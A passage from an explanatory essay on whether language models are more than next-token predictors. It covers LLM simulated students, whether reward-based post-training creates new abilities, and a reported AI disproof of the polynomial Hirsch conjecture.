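A student who doesn't know how to borrow will rarely get from 63 to 57 just by hearing "try again". The models apparently responded to any correction by solving the problem themselves. The test didn't include real students, some of whom would also find their mistake without an explanation, so it doesn't measure how unrealistic these figures are.

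*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) says such failures occur because a model can't "unknow" what it has learned. But a model can learn to act as if it didn't know. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference, but training on examples of suitable responses made some of them far more selective about when to change their answer. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) likewise cites evidence that training substantially improves simulated students.

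### Does post-training create ability?

If post-training only brings out what a model learned from prediction, assistants are weak evidence that good answers can come from anything other than prediction. Many people see post-training this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes readers who think of it as extra layers on a machine that basically still runs on next-token prediction.

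There is good evidence for part of this view. A base model can act as a rough assistant if its prompt looks like the right transcript, and its loss helps forecast the assistant's performance. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The trained versions were right more often on the first attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when every model had many attempts. Training had mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce.

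Other results suggest that rewards can also create new abilities in language models. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with rewards for much longer and on more varied problems. It then solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The original was not a pure base model, since it had already learned from another model's written reasoning. Rewards can certainly create ability in other kinds of system. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, without seeing any human games.

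Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training with rewards raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

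Rewards can improve a model only so far, because they can reinforce only solutions it has produced at least once. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will hardly ever receive a reward. But if it first improves on shorter problems that use the same steps, it will begin to succeed on the longer ones too. So learning to predict can supply the initial successes that rewards reinforce, but it doesn't determine what the model can eventually do.

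### An answer that no dialog contained

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you need at most three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that you never need more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape that needs slightly more. The polynomial version makes the weaker claim that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions.

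The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove this version. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof that one of its internal models had found. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, notes that the disproof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

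Before then, experts disagreed about the conjecture, and according to Huiberts most would not have bet either way. If someone in a dialog had asked a mathematician whether it was true, the mathematician would most likely have said that nobody knew. A perfect predictor of those dialogs would have given that reply most of the probability and a correct disproof almost none. The right answer was therefore a bad prediction, even though the experts hadn't made a mistake.

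The case can't show what prediction alone can achieve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used, what its instructions were or how much people guided it. The model probably had extensive post-training, as OpenAI's other recent models have. The case also doesn't show that prediction contributed little, since a model can learn definitions and methods of proof from text and combine them in a way nobody has written down.
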